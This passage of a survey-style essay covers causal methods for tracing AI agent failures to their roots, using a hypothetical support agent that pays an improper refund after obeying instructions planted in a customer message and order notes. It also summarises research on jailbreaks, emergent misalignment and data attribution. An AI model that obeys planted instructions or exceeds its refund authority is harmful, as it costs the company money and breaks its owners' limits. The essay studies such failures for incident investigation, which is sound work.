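Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, give a more principled reason to penalise length. They score a chain by how probable all its events become once the root causes have happened, relative to how rare the failure was. In one example, a failure with a probability of 1 in 100 million needs four events in a row. The first and third each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the second always follows the first, and the fourth follows the third 1 time in 100. If the first and third are named as root causes, the chain scores 0.75, because the fourth event is still somewhat unlikely. They also show that a chain can score badly even if each event in it strongly explains the next.

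### Ten known causes

Laurentino and colleagues tested their method on three synthetic models of microservices, using ten scenarios in which they knew the true cause. They ran the ranking with each of the five measures. Counting the matches in their tables gives these results.

| Measure | Root causes found, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| PN | 9 |
| PNS | 8 |
| PS | 6 |
| Weak PN | 6 |
| Weak PS | 0 |

The paper describes weak PN more favorably than these results support. It says that PN and weak PN both find the right causes "consistently", and calls both winners. But weak PN missed four of the ten, as many as PS, which the paper describes as underperforming. Weak PN may still be worth using because it takes much less computation, but the test doesn't show that it is nearly as good as PN.

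All five measures missed the same scenario, in which a surge of traffic caused the outage. Traffic was a hidden variable in that model, and the search moves only between observed variables, so it could not have identified traffic as the cause. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that hidden influences can also leave the data compatible with several sets of root causes. If a hidden variable affects two services, a fault in the first can change the statistical relationship between them, so the second may appear to have changed too. The paper's method trains neural networks to reproduce both the normal and the faulty data, and looks for the parts whose behaviour must have changed. It ranked the true cause first 88% of the time on one microservice application and 78% on another, compared with 75% and 71% for the best competing method. These applications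 are a more realistic test than Laurentino and colleagues' models, but the method doesn't calculate PN.

The difference between nine and eight correct answers is a single scenario, and Laurentino and colleagues report no comparison with methods other than their own. They also turned every measurement into a yes or no, such as whether latency was above a threshold, which hides how bad a problem was.

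They also reduced each range for PN to a single number, listing the minimum, maximum, mean and midpoint as options. This is a problem because the choice can decide the ranking. If one cause has a PN between 0.2 and 0.9 and another between 0.5 and 0.6, the second ranks higher by the minimum, the first ranks higher by the maximum, and they tie by the midpoint. The ranking should leave these two causes unordered, because the data can't show which has the higher PN.

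Finally, they combined readings over a period to find the cause of a persistent problem, whereas the refund happened once. Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* that investigators often have only one or a few samples of the faulty behaviour, which severely limits most methods.

### Dividing an unusual event among its causes

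Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, developed a method that works on a single event. They first score how unusual the event was by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability of an event at least as extreme. If that probability is 1 in 1,000, the score is 6.9. They then divide the score among the variables, so listing more variables doesn't increase it.

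To find a variable's share, they ask whether the event would still have been extreme if that part of the system had behaved normally. They work out the noise values behind the actual event, replace one with random draws from its usual distribution, and see how much less likely the extreme outcome becomes. The answer depends on which other noise values they have already replaced, so they average over every possible order of replacement. This average is the *Shapley value*, which game theorists devised to divide a payoff fairly among players. In an imaginary online shop where one customer waited far too long for a page, the method attributes 58% of the delay's unusualness to the web service, 40% to the database, and 1% each to the shipping and buying services.

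Shapley values can differ sharply from PN. Suppose an outage happens only when traffic is high (half the time) and a disk fails (1 time in 1,000). If either had been absent, there would have been no outage, so both have a PN of 1. Budhathoki and colleagues' formula gives each event a Shapley value equal to the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0.7 for the traffic and 6.9 for the disk, so the disk gets 91% of the total.

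That sensibly answers the question of what was out of the ordinary, but it gives a permanent weakness a share of zero. For example, if the refund tool has always paid any amount without approval, that weakness gets no share, even if an approval step would certainly have stopped the refund. PN would be more useful to a company deciding what to repair.

The method needs a correct causal graph, the function that produces each variable, and a way to recover the noise from the observed values. In simulations with 1,000 random graphs, it ranked the causes of 10,000 outliers better than a simple ordering by how unusual each variable was. Its accuracy fell when Budhathoki and colleagues deleted 10 to 40% of the arrows from the graph, but it did no worse than the simple ordering. They also applied it to four days of extreme flow on an English river in March 2019, and it attributed most of the flow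 to the tributaries upstream. They call these results "sensible", but nobody knows the right answer to check them against.

The number of possible orders grows very fast with the number of variables. An exact calculation takes minutes for a few tens of variables, and beyond that investigators have to sample. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) uses gradients to get a related attribution with less computation. Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, study single failed runs that unfold over time, where every part of the system at every moment is a separate candidate. They avoid the long calculation by testing each candidate alone, and argue that two root causes are very unlikely to occur at exactly the same moment. Testing candidates alone could miss a failure that disappears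 only when someone corrects two things together.

### When the model has seen only normal behaviour

An investigator usually has to estimate the functions in a causal model from past data, most of it from normal operation. In an earlier version of Orchard and colleagues' paper, Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) call the counterfactual approach "statistically ill-posed" because it relies on estimates where there is hardly any data. Two of them, Patrick Blöbaum and Dominik Janzing, had helped develop the Shapley method.

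Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis using In-Distribution Interventions*, trace the problem to the first step of a counterfactual calculation, in which the investigator infers the noise. Suppose a service normally has up to 10 requests waiting, and its delay in milliseconds is about equal to that number. When it is overloaded, it drops requests, so its delay never goes much above 20. One day there are 50 requests and the delay is 21. A model fitted to the normal data predicts a delay of 50 and attributes the difference to noise of −29. If the investigator then asks what the delay would have been with 5 requests, the model gives 5 − 29, or −24 milliseconds, which is impossible.

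Their method, called In-Distribution Interventions (IDI), doesn't infer the noise. It draws new noise from the usual range, say −2 to 2, and predicts a delay between 3 and 7. A root cause has to pass two tests:

- **Anomaly:** the variable is behaving unusually while its direct causes are not.
- **Fix:** if the variable had taken a usual value, the failure would not have occurred.

If several variables pass the first test, IDI uses Shapley values to divide the credit for fixing the failure among them.

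Nagalapatti and colleagues compared IDI with Budhathoki and colleagues' method and with a version of IDI that uses counterfactuals for the second test. They tested the methods on PetShop, a dataset of delays in a cloud application, and on synthetic systems with several root causes at once. The figures are the shares of true causes that each method ranked at the top.

| Test | Budhathoki and colleagues | IDI with counterfactuals | IDI |
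|---|---|---|---|
| PetShop, low latency | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| PetShop, high latency | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| PetShop, temporal latency | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Synthetic, non-linear, noise recoverable | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Synthetic, non-linear, noise not recoverable | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

Much of IDI's advantage on PetShop comes from the anomaly test, which removes most candidates before the fix test is applied. A simple search that uses a version of the anomaly test and skips the fix test scored 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00, almost as well as IDI. The fix test mattered more in the synthetic systems, where Nagalapatti and colleagues had added anomalies that had little effect on the outcome. The simple search scored at most 0.40 there when there were several causes.

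IDI assumes at most one root cause on any path to the failure. If a bad upgrade causes a program to leak and the program also has its own fault, IDI may discard the program's fault because the variable upstream of it already looks unusual.

The fix test with new noise measures much the same thing as weak PN, yet it beat counterfactuals here, while PN beat weak PN in Laurentino and colleagues' test. The data probably explain the difference. Laurentino and colleagues bounded PN using the observed frequencies of yes-or-no variables, and did not have to extend a fitted curve to conditions outside the data it was fitted to. Nagalapatti and colleagues acknowledge that with enough training data, counterfactual estimates converge on the truth, while IDI's error stays about as large as the usual variation in the noise. In a small experiment where the noise varied a great deal, counterfactuals did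 slightly better. A language model's random draws can be enough to determine whether a refund goes out, so the refund case is probably more like that experiment than like PetShop.

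## When does ranking by necessity mislead?

A ranking by PN can mislead even if every value in it is correct, because PN can be 0 for a cause that did all the damage and 1 for a cause that explains nothing.

### Two planted instructions

Suppose the customer's message contains one planted instruction, the order notes that the agent looks up contain another, and either alone would certainly have led to the refund. Removing only one would not prevent the refund, so each has a PN of 0, but removing both would, so the pair has a PN of 1. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. An investigator who scored the instructions one at a time would rule out both.

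The simplest remedy is to score pairs of candidate causes as well as single ones. Ten candidates form only 45 pairs, compared with 1,023 non-empty sets of all sizes. Shah instead uses Shapley values to divide credit among steps that interact.

Scoring pairs doesn't help with *pre-emption*, where one cause produces the failure before the other can. Suppose the shop refunds each order only once. The agent obeys the instruction in the message, so the order has already been refunded by the time the agent reads the order notes. The PNs are the same as before, but this time only the instruction in the message led to the payment.

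Halpern and Pearl developed a definition of *actual cause* that covers such cases. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*, use a version with three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both happened.
2. The outcome changes if the investigator changes the cause while holding some set of other variables at the values they actually had. The set can be empty, which gives the ordinary "but for" test.
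3. No smaller part of the cause meets the first two conditions.

They use a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is an actual cause. Nothing we could hold fixed gives the same result for Billy's throw. Likewise, if we hold fixed the fact that the order notes triggered no payment and remove the instruction in the message, no refund goes out, so the instruction is an actual cause of the refund.

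When the two instructions work simultaneously, the actual cause is the pair, and each instruction is only part of it. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a *degree of responsibility* for such cases. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the given variable. Each of two instructions gets a half, and each of ten would get a tenth.

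These definitions take a lot of computation to apply. To check one candidate, an investigator may have to try every set of other variables, and 20 variables form about a million sets. Halpern and Pearl revised their original definition after other researchers found problems with it, and *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern, 2014) showed that the revision made causes harder to check. The definition above comes from Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) and makes causes easier to check. The investigator has to find a set that works, which may take a long search but is easy to confirm afterwards, and then rule out every smaller cause.

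Finding all the causes of an event takes longer still. Woydt and colleagues published the first method that provably finds all of them. They consider it practical for models with up to 15 variables, but an agent's trajectory can easily have more steps than that.

### Sampling instead of searching

Urbaniak and colleagues propose a measure called *Probabilistic Causal Impact* (PCI) to make actual causality usable on larger models. Their main example is an imaginary bank that checks only men's credit and rejects all women. Alice has bad credit, and the bank turns her down. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still turned her down. Better credit would not have helped, because the bank never looked at it. So neither her gender nor her credit passes the "but for" test. However, if we hold fixed the fact that Alice never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets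 her the loan.

The Halpern–Pearl definition requires at least one set of variables that, when held fixed, reveals that the outcome depends on the candidate, so a computer may have to check every set. PCI draws sets at random, for each one compares what happens when the candidate changes with what happens when it stays the same, and averages the results. This gives a score instead of a yes or no, and under certain conditions the score is above zero exactly when the candidate is an actual cause.

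The investigator can also give freak circumstances less weight. Suppose someone drops a match beside a petrol pump and starts a fire. Someone else drops a match far away, and it lights the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the pump. Dropping the match is an actual cause of the fire in both cases, but it can get a lower score in the second.

In tests with a 60-minute limit on cheap hardware, an exact search ran out of time at 17 variables. PCI ran out of time at between 73 and 145 variables, and with 89 variables it was right 85% of the time. However, random sampling can miss a dependence that only a few sets reveal, and in the worst case PCI is as slow as the exact search. PCI also needs a complete causal model that a computer can simulate. For the refund, that model would have to include how the agent responds to each combination of instructions, whereas the bounds on PN need only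 failure rates.

### Electricity also has a PN of 1

The refund would not have gone out without electricity, an internet connection or a language model. Each has a PN of 1 and is an actual cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, but nobody would put them in an incident report. Missing safeguards present the same problem. The company had no approval step, but it also had no employee reading every message before the agent did, and an investigator could list such absences indefinitely.

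Comparing the failure with a similar case that ended well removes many of these candidates. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2022) uses the hypothetical case of a woman whose bank has refused her a loan and who compares herself with a similar applicant who got one. If an investigator likewise compares the conversation that led to the refund with a similar one that ended harmlessly, electricity is no longer a candidate, because both conversations had it. The candidate "having a model at all" becomes "having this model instead of last month's".

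The investigator also needs a notion of what is normal. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) discusses Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock's extension of the Halpern–Pearl definition, in which norms influence which causes stand out. "Normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. A refund tool that has always paid any amount without approval is normal in the first sense, but abnormal in the second if company policy requires approval for large refunds. In that case, the missing approval belongs in the report.

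In *AUDITA* (2026), a system for auditing failures in groups of AI agents, a missing action can count as a cause only if an agent had a duty to act. This makes the list of omissions finite, but it also makes the ranking depend on who wrote the duties. A company that never required approval could leave the missing approval out of the report. Investigators should probably state which norms they used to define the duties.

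Ordinary events can matter too. Suppose a company's filter for planted instructions is off on half of all days. Staff are supposed to disable the refund tool on those days, but they forget 1 time in 1,000. A bad refund goes out whenever the filter is off and the tool is on. The tool is on about half the time, so its being on is not unusual. But leaving it on every day would raise the share of days with a bad refund from 0.05% to 50%. Haghighat and Janzing give an abstract example with this structure. They treat the equivalent of the filter being off as *context*, an event that is not a root cause but is needed for the explanation to make sense.

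### Causes and root causes

PN favours causes close to the failure, as Lu and colleagues proved. Their alternative is the *probability of root cause* (PRC), which is the probability that a candidate meets two conditions in the case under investigation:

- **Cause:** changing the candidate would have changed the outcome.
- **Root:** changing other variables would not have changed the outcome by way of this candidate.

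Their example is a patient who doesn't exercise, eats badly and has both heart disease and high blood pressure. In their model, lack of exercise and a bad diet can each cause heart disease, which can raise blood pressure. The PN values below take into account everything known about the patient.

| Candidate | PN | PRC |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| No exercise | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Unhealthy diet | 0.19 | 0.19 |
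| Nothing on the list | – | 0.22 |

Heart disease drops from first place to second because much of its PN is attributable to the habits that led to it. In this model, heart disease is three times as common among people with both bad habits as among people with neither, so its PRC is a third of its PN. The last row is useful because a ranking by PN always puts some candidate first, even if the real cause is missing from the list.

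The same formula works for the refund. The agent decides to refund 30% of the time with the planted instruction and 2% without it, so the decision's PN of 1 is multiplied by 0.02/0.30. This gives the decision a PRC of 0.07, compared with 0.93 for the planted instruction. The tool call never happens without the decision, so its PRC is 0. Splitting the call into a request and a payment would therefore add nothing to the ranking, whereas this kind of split raised the score of a whole chain under Laurentino and colleagues' method.

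PRC requires monotonicity, no confounding and independent noise, and monotonicity is doubtful for prompts. Which cause counts as the root also depends on where the list of candidates begins. If the investigator adds the web forum where the customer found the planted instruction, some of the instruction's share may shift to the forum.

PRC does protect investigators who repeatedly ask "why?" from assuming that a cause of a cause must also be a cause of the outcome. Suppose the shop's main payment service is down and the refund goes out through a backup. The breakdown caused the shop to use the backup, and the backup made the payment. But the breakdown didn't cause the payment, because the main service would have paid too. Lu and colleagues use an abstract version of this case to show that the assumption can be wrong.

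*DeFA* (2026) uses a language model to find the decisive error in a failed agent run. The model judges whether correcting each suspect step would have turned failure into success. If several steps qualify, it compares the evidence and how directly each step explains the failure. In one example with three linked steps, it chose the middle one, where the agent had overlooked an entry in a table. This choice matched the benchmark's human-readable label. The method is more flexible than PRC, but how directly a step explains a failure is a matter of judgement, and a different model might choose a different step.

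### When failures are rare

Haghighat and Janzing's score for a chain of events is

score = 1 − log P(all events in the chain | do(root causes)) / log P(failure)

A score of 1 means the root causes made the whole chain certain. A negative score means that even given its root causes, the chain was less likely than the failure was in the first place. In the paper's example of a four-event chain, naming the last event as a third root cause raises the score from 0.75 to 1. The paper recommends weighing the score against simplicity, since adding root causes tends to improve it.

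They also used the score to check a language model's explanation. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a plausible account of how an imaginary American became homeless. It described a man who developed schizophrenia, lost several jobs, was evicted, had no family to help him and ended up on the streets. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probability of each step given the one before as 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2, and the probability of long-term homelessness as 0.0005. The score is only 0.29. The third step is the weakest, because an eviction doesn't explain why the man has no family support. His illness might, so adding an arrow from the illness to the loss of support in the causal graph would improve the explanation. Even a high score wouldn't show that the account was true, because the graph could still be wrong.

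The score has no explicit test of necessity, and Haghighat and Janzing argue that it hardly needs one, because a cause that makes a rare failure much more likely was probably necessary for it. Other causes could have produced the same failure, but they are also rare and probably weren't present on the same occasion. With monotonicity and no confounding, the failure rate without the cause can't exceed the overall rate *r*, so if the rate with the cause is *p*, PN is at least 1 − *r*/*p*. In one of their examples, a failure happens 1 time in 148. A cause that raises this to about 1 in 55 has a score of only 0.2, but its PN is at least 0.63.

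This is a weakness of using PN to rank causes. Suppose a certain kind of bad refund happens once in a million conversations. One flaw raises the rate to 1 in 10,000, and another raises it to 1 in 2.

| Flaw | Failure rate with the flaw | Lowest possible PN | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Second | 1 in 2 | 0.999998 | 0.95 |

Both flaws were almost certainly necessary for the failures that occurred with them, so their probabilities of necessity (PN) are nearly equal. An investigator could not estimate such a small difference in PN, but the difference in score is large.

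The score also ranks some background conditions low. Every improper refund requires an order, so the order's existence has a PN of 1. But nearly all orders end without an improper refund, so the score for the order's existence is close to 0. Haghighat and Janzing left out counterfactuals partly for this reason, as they want explanations that apply to many cases. An investigator who has to explain a particular refund may still need PN.

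### "There is no root cause"

Some safety researchers reject the search for a root cause. The physician Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calls it "fundamentally wrong" because complex systems have many layers of defence, so an accident happens only when several small failures combine. Each failure is necessary, but they are sufficient only together. *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient* applies the same argument to software outages and suggests that people settle on one cause for reasons such as wanting someone to blame or the investigation to end.

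In *Dekkers FieldGuide* (2017), Sidney Dekker criticises the related "bad apple theory", the belief that complex systems would be fine if it weren't for a few unreliable people. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* describes "root cause seduction", in which assuming that accidents have a root cause gives investigators an illusion of control.

Much of this is compatible with PN. If the refund needed a planted instruction, a filter that missed it and a tool that paid without approval, all three have a PN of 1. PN values don't have to add up to 1, because they are not shares of the blame. The objection does count against a ranking that breaks such a tie just to name one top cause. Cook's rule also has exceptions, since neither of two simultaneous planted instructions is necessary on its own.

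Cook also objects that hindsight makes warning signs seem more obvious than they were, which leads investigators to conclude that the staff should have noticed them. PN uses knowledge of the outcome to estimate what would have happened otherwise, not whether someone was careless. But hindsight can still influence which candidates and contrasts an investigator chooses. Examining conversations that ended well would help, because the same warning signs may appear there too.

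Cook also doubts that fixing the causes of one accident does much to prevent the next, because a system's mix of hidden faults keeps changing and the same accident is very unlikely to happen twice. This argument is less convincing for an AI agent, because the same weights and system prompt may serve thousands of customers, and anyone who finds a planted instruction that works can send it again.

### Deciding what to fix

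Suppose the support agent handles 100,000 conversations, and 100 of them contain a planted instruction. At the earlier failure rates, it makes 30 improper refunds in those 100 conversations and 1,998 in the rest. The company is considering a perfect filter for planted instructions and an approval step that would stop 90% of all improper refunds.

| Candidate cause of the refund | PN | Refunds that the fix would prevent |
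|---|---|---|
| Planted instruction | 0.93 | 28 |
| No approval step | 0.90 | 1,825 |

The planted instruction ranks first, but the approval step would prevent about 65 times as many improper refunds as blocking planted instructions would, because most improper refunds don't involve a planted instruction.

Ranking by necessity can also mislead because it ignores the drawbacks of each fix. Watson and colleagues let users rank possible changes by their own preferences. In their example, a loan applicant could qualify by saving more or by getting a degree, and she prefers to save because she has just started a new job. Requiring approval for refunds would delay honest customers, and Cook warns that fixes made after accidents usually make a system more complex, which creates new ways for it to fail. The company might therefore require approval only for large refunds, even though this would prevent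 fewer improper ones.

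## How can data, weights, prompts and tools be compared as causes?

To compare the parts of an AI system as causes of the refund, an investigator has to know how each part could have led to it. The training data and training choices, such as the learning method, produce the weights. Chance also affects the weights, because a random seed usually sets their starting values and the order of the training examples. The weights, the system prompt, the customer's message and any retrieved text then produce the agent's first action. The agent reads the tool result from that action before taking the next one, and this repeats until the refund is paid. The serving software can change both what the model reads and what its actions do.

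In this causal graph, the training data can affect the refund only through the weights. Two models with identical weights would behave alike even if they had been trained on different data. Data and weights are therefore not competing causes, just as the security upgrade and the memory leak were not. Retraining without some suspect examples is one way to replace the weights, and it tests a narrower question than swapping in a different model. The exception is a document that the company used for training and also put in the agent's search index, because the agent can also retrieve that document through search.

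### A contrast for each part

The experiments below all start from the conversation that failed.

| Candidate | Contrast | Experiment | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Last week's version | Replay the conversation with the old prompt | Low | Which edit mattered |
| Planted text | The same message without it | Replay with the text deleted | Low | Why the agent obeyed it |
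| Tool result | The same order record with harmless notes | Replay with the result substituted | Low, but needs a mock tool | What the real tools would have returned later |
| Serving software | The previous filter | Replay with the old filter | Moderate | Whether the model would have refused without help |
| Weights | The previous model | Replay with the old model | Low if the company kept it | Whether data, method or chance made the difference |
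| Training data | The same data without the suspect examples | Retrain several models and replay with each | High | Whether the model that failed would have changed |

Shah's software can already edit the text an agent has seen, substitute a tool result, or swap the model from a chosen step onwards. To test the weights, an investigator should swap the model from the first step, because a model swapped in halfway has to continue from the old model's decisions.

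An investigator could also ask the agent what it relied on. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) describes a way to train models to answer. The method measures whether a user's suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool output or another AI's answer influenced what the model wrote. It then trains the model to end its answer with a line reporting the measured influence. That line might help an investigator choose which contrast to test first, but the investigator would still need to run the test.

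The framework by Ezell and colleagues includes several candidate causes that this table omits. It lists human feedback separately from training data, because raters may reward agreeable answers over correct ones. The learning method can also be at fault, for instance when later training makes a model forget something important. An agent may have access to more tools than its task requires, or be unable to see all of a tool's error messages. The task itself may be vague, conflict with other instructions, or come with too little time or money. Most of these causes have an obvious contrast, such as a clearer request or an agent without the refund tool.

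Their third category, after system and contextual factors, is *cognitive errors*, which are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. System and contextual factors lead to these errors, which are closest to the incident. An engineer can't replace a cognitive error, just as they can't replace the decision to refund, so cognitive errors don't belong in the same ranking as prompts and weights.

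### Why logs can't rank data or weights

Planted text appears in some conversations and not others, so a company can search its logs to see whether failures occur more often with it. The weights are usually the same in every logged conversation, in which case the logs give the failure rate with those weights but contain no cases without them. The same is true of the training data and of a system prompt that nobody has edited.

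Logs are more useful for comparing two versions of a model when both were running at the same time. Suppose a company sends a random 10% of its conversations to a new model. The new model makes improper refunds in 6% of its conversations, and the old model does so in 2%. Because this is a randomised experiment, it shows that the new weights have a probability of necessity (PN) of at least 0.67. If the company had instead given the new model to its largest customers first, the comparison would be confounded.

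Even a perfect comparison of an old model and a new one doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because the learning method and random seed may have changed at the same time.

### Removing data and retraining

The most direct test of training data is to remove the suspect examples, retrain and see whether the new model still fails. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, did this for *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to test questions were harmful. They then removed a fifth of the examples, chosen in different ways, and trained 12 models for each way of choosing.

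| Examples removed | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| A random 20% | About 45% |
| The 20% with the highest estimated influence | 40% |
| The 20% with the lowest estimated influence | Almost 55% |

The bad advice as a whole has a PN close to 1, because the original model very rarely gave misaligned answers. But for the most influential fifth of the examples, the lower bound on PN is only 1 − 40/45, or 0.11. The examples are largely redundant, since training on 5% of them produced about as much misalignment as training on all of them. The failure is overdetermined on a much larger scale than with two planted instructions, so testing the examples one at a time would probably suggest that none of them was a cause.

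The last row is also a reason to be cautious about assuming monotonicity. Removing the least influential examples made the model worse, so those examples must have been preventing some harmful answers, even though they were bad advice too.

Retraining also changes a model for reasons unrelated to the missing data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small model's harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82 after the same further training, depending on the random seed.

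Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied this variation in 150 models with a billion parameters each. They took 25 collections of training data and used models from three separate *pretraining* runs on each. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They gave every model the same safety training and measured how often each of about 3,200 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded. They then correlated these success rates between pairs of models:

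- **Same pretraining run, different seed for safety training:** 0.98
- **Same data, different pretraining run:** 0.81
- **Different data and different pretraining run:** 0.78

A new pretraining run had a much larger effect than new data on which prompts worked. The data mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models. This suggests that a company can learn more from retraining about its model's general failure rate than about one particular conversation. But these comparisons used whole collections of text, and a small set of examples about refunds might have a much more specific effect.

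### Three retrained models

Suppose the original agent issues the refund in 40% of replays of the failed conversation. The company trains three new models without the suspect data, each with a different seed, and replays the conversation with each model.

| Model without the suspect data | Failure rate | Lower bound on PN |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.75 |
| Second | 25% | 0.38 |
| Third | 45% | 0 |

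The upper bound is 1 in every case. A company that could retrain only once might have concluded that the data was probably necessary for the failure, or found no evidence that it was, depending on the seed.

The company also needs *control* models, which it retrains with the suspect data still included. Suppose three of these fail in 15%, 30% and 50% of replays. Their average is 32%, compared with 27% for the models without the data, so most of the fall from the original 40% came from retraining itself. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) uses controls of this kind to study biases in language models. It repeats the models' *fine-tuning* (shorter training after pretraining) with three seeds and checks whether the results match the original models.

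The averages describe what usually happens when someone trains a model on this data, whereas PN concerns the model that failed. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) make this distinction in *MAGIC*. Most research examines how a newly trained model would behave without certain examples, but they examine how one specific model would have behaved without them. This means keeping the original starting weights and order of examples, which are part of the noise in a structural causal model of training.

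Reusing the noise takes care even in a small experiment. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) removed single examples from the training data of a small language model. They kept the seed the same and took each example out of its batch without moving the others. Letting later examples move up to fill the gap would have changed the order of training as well as the data.

Repeating a pretraining run with its original seed may not reproduce the original model. Chang and colleagues repeated one run twice with its original seed, on their own hardware. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds were. Tiny differences in how processors carry out the arithmetic can apparently grow during training and produce different models.

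In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. They found training examples whose removal barely changes the average result but greatly changes how much results vary between runs. For instance, removing some data might leave the average refund rate at 40% but produce some models that almost always give refunds and others that almost never do, which a comparison of averages would miss.

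The contrast is harder to define when a model's behaviour determines its later training data, as in reinforcement learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that removing one early experience from training also changes the later ones. The investigator has to decide whether to keep the recorded later experiences or let the model generate new ones.

### Predicting the effect without retraining

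*Data attribution* methods try to predict what retraining would show. Many use *influence functions*, which estimate how the trained weights would shift if one example counted slightly less. For a model with N training examples, the predicted effect of removing example k is

change in loss ≈ (1/N) × g<sub>out</sub><sup>⊤</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> g<sub>k</sub>

The loss here measures how improbable the output under investigation is according to the model. The vectors g<sub>out</sub> and g<sub>k</sub> describe how the loss on that output and on the example, respectively, changes with the weights. H describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the weights move when the example is removed. If the result is positive, removing the example is predicted to make the output less likely.

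The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that training finds a single best set of weights, which is unrealistic for a language model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that influence functions can be derived without this assumption, as an approximation to tracing an example's effect through a long training run. H is far too large to calculate for a language model, so practical methods approximate it.

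Researchers test these methods by removing random sets of examples, retraining, and correlating the predicted results with the actual ones. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked all the sets correctly.

| Method | Model | Data removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom) | Gemma-2B, fine-tuning | Random 1% | 0.97 |
| EK-FAC (tested by Li and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | Random half | 0.39 |
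| LoRIF (Li and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | Random half | 0.34 |
| LoRIF (Li and colleagues) | GPT-2 small | One example at a time | 0.40 |

MAGIC is so accurate partly because it calculates the influence of training data on one specific model, with all the randomness fixed. It calculates this influence exactly by working backwards through the whole training run, instead of approximating it from the finished model. Its accuracy falls as more data is removed, but Ilyas and Engstrom found that older methods stayed below 0.4 in the same tests.

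MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to be run again for every output under study. This is a serious drawback for a researcher with thousands of outputs, and Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* by studying combinations of outputs together. For an incident investigator, who may have only one output to explain, the larger obstacle is the need to repeat the training run, which a company using someone else's model can't do.

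An accurate prediction of how removing data changes the loss gives a lower bound on PN. Suppose the failure depends on a single token, such as a choice between "refund" and "refuse". The loss is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, so if removing some data would raise the loss by Δ, the failure rate would fall from p to p × e<sup>−Δ</sup>. The lower bound on PN is then 1 − e<sup>−Δ</sup>. A rise of 0.69 would halve the failure rate and give a bound of 0.5. The size of the predicted changes must be right, not just their ranking. Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC's predictions are close in absolute terms, while those of older methods are not of the right order of magnitude.

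Methods that take less compute are better suited to finding possible causes than to confirming them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that started from a harmful answer and identified the harmful examples hidden in a fine-tuning set with nearly 100% precision. *DATE-LM* (2025) also tests the examples it finds. It plants false facts in the training data, removes the ten highest-ranked examples for each fact, and retrains the model to see whether it still repeats the fact. Data attribution did better than simpler baselines on this test.

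Planted examples are probably easier to find than the causes of a real failure, which may be repetitive and hard to tell apart. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of repetition by teaching models invented facts. When they increased the number of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents found by TRAK, a popular attribution method, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The share found by EK-FAC, another method, fell from 0.70 to 0.45.

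Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to two features of the methods. The standard calculation gives little weight to words that the model already predicts confidently, though these may be the words that state the fact. It also averages over the whole document, so a few important words have little effect on the result. Correcting both raised the share of documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. The first correction also helped on a separate test with real retraining, but they still advise caution in high-stakes uses.

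A plain search for matching words did well in their test because the invented facts contained distinctive terms. It may do worse at tracing behaviour. Li and colleagues found one training example that seemed to influence answers to many different sensitive questions. The assistant in that example recognised that a request was harmful, added a disclaimer and complied anyway. A search for similar examples missed it because the questions were about other subjects. Li and colleagues did not retrain the model without this example, so its influence remains an estimate.

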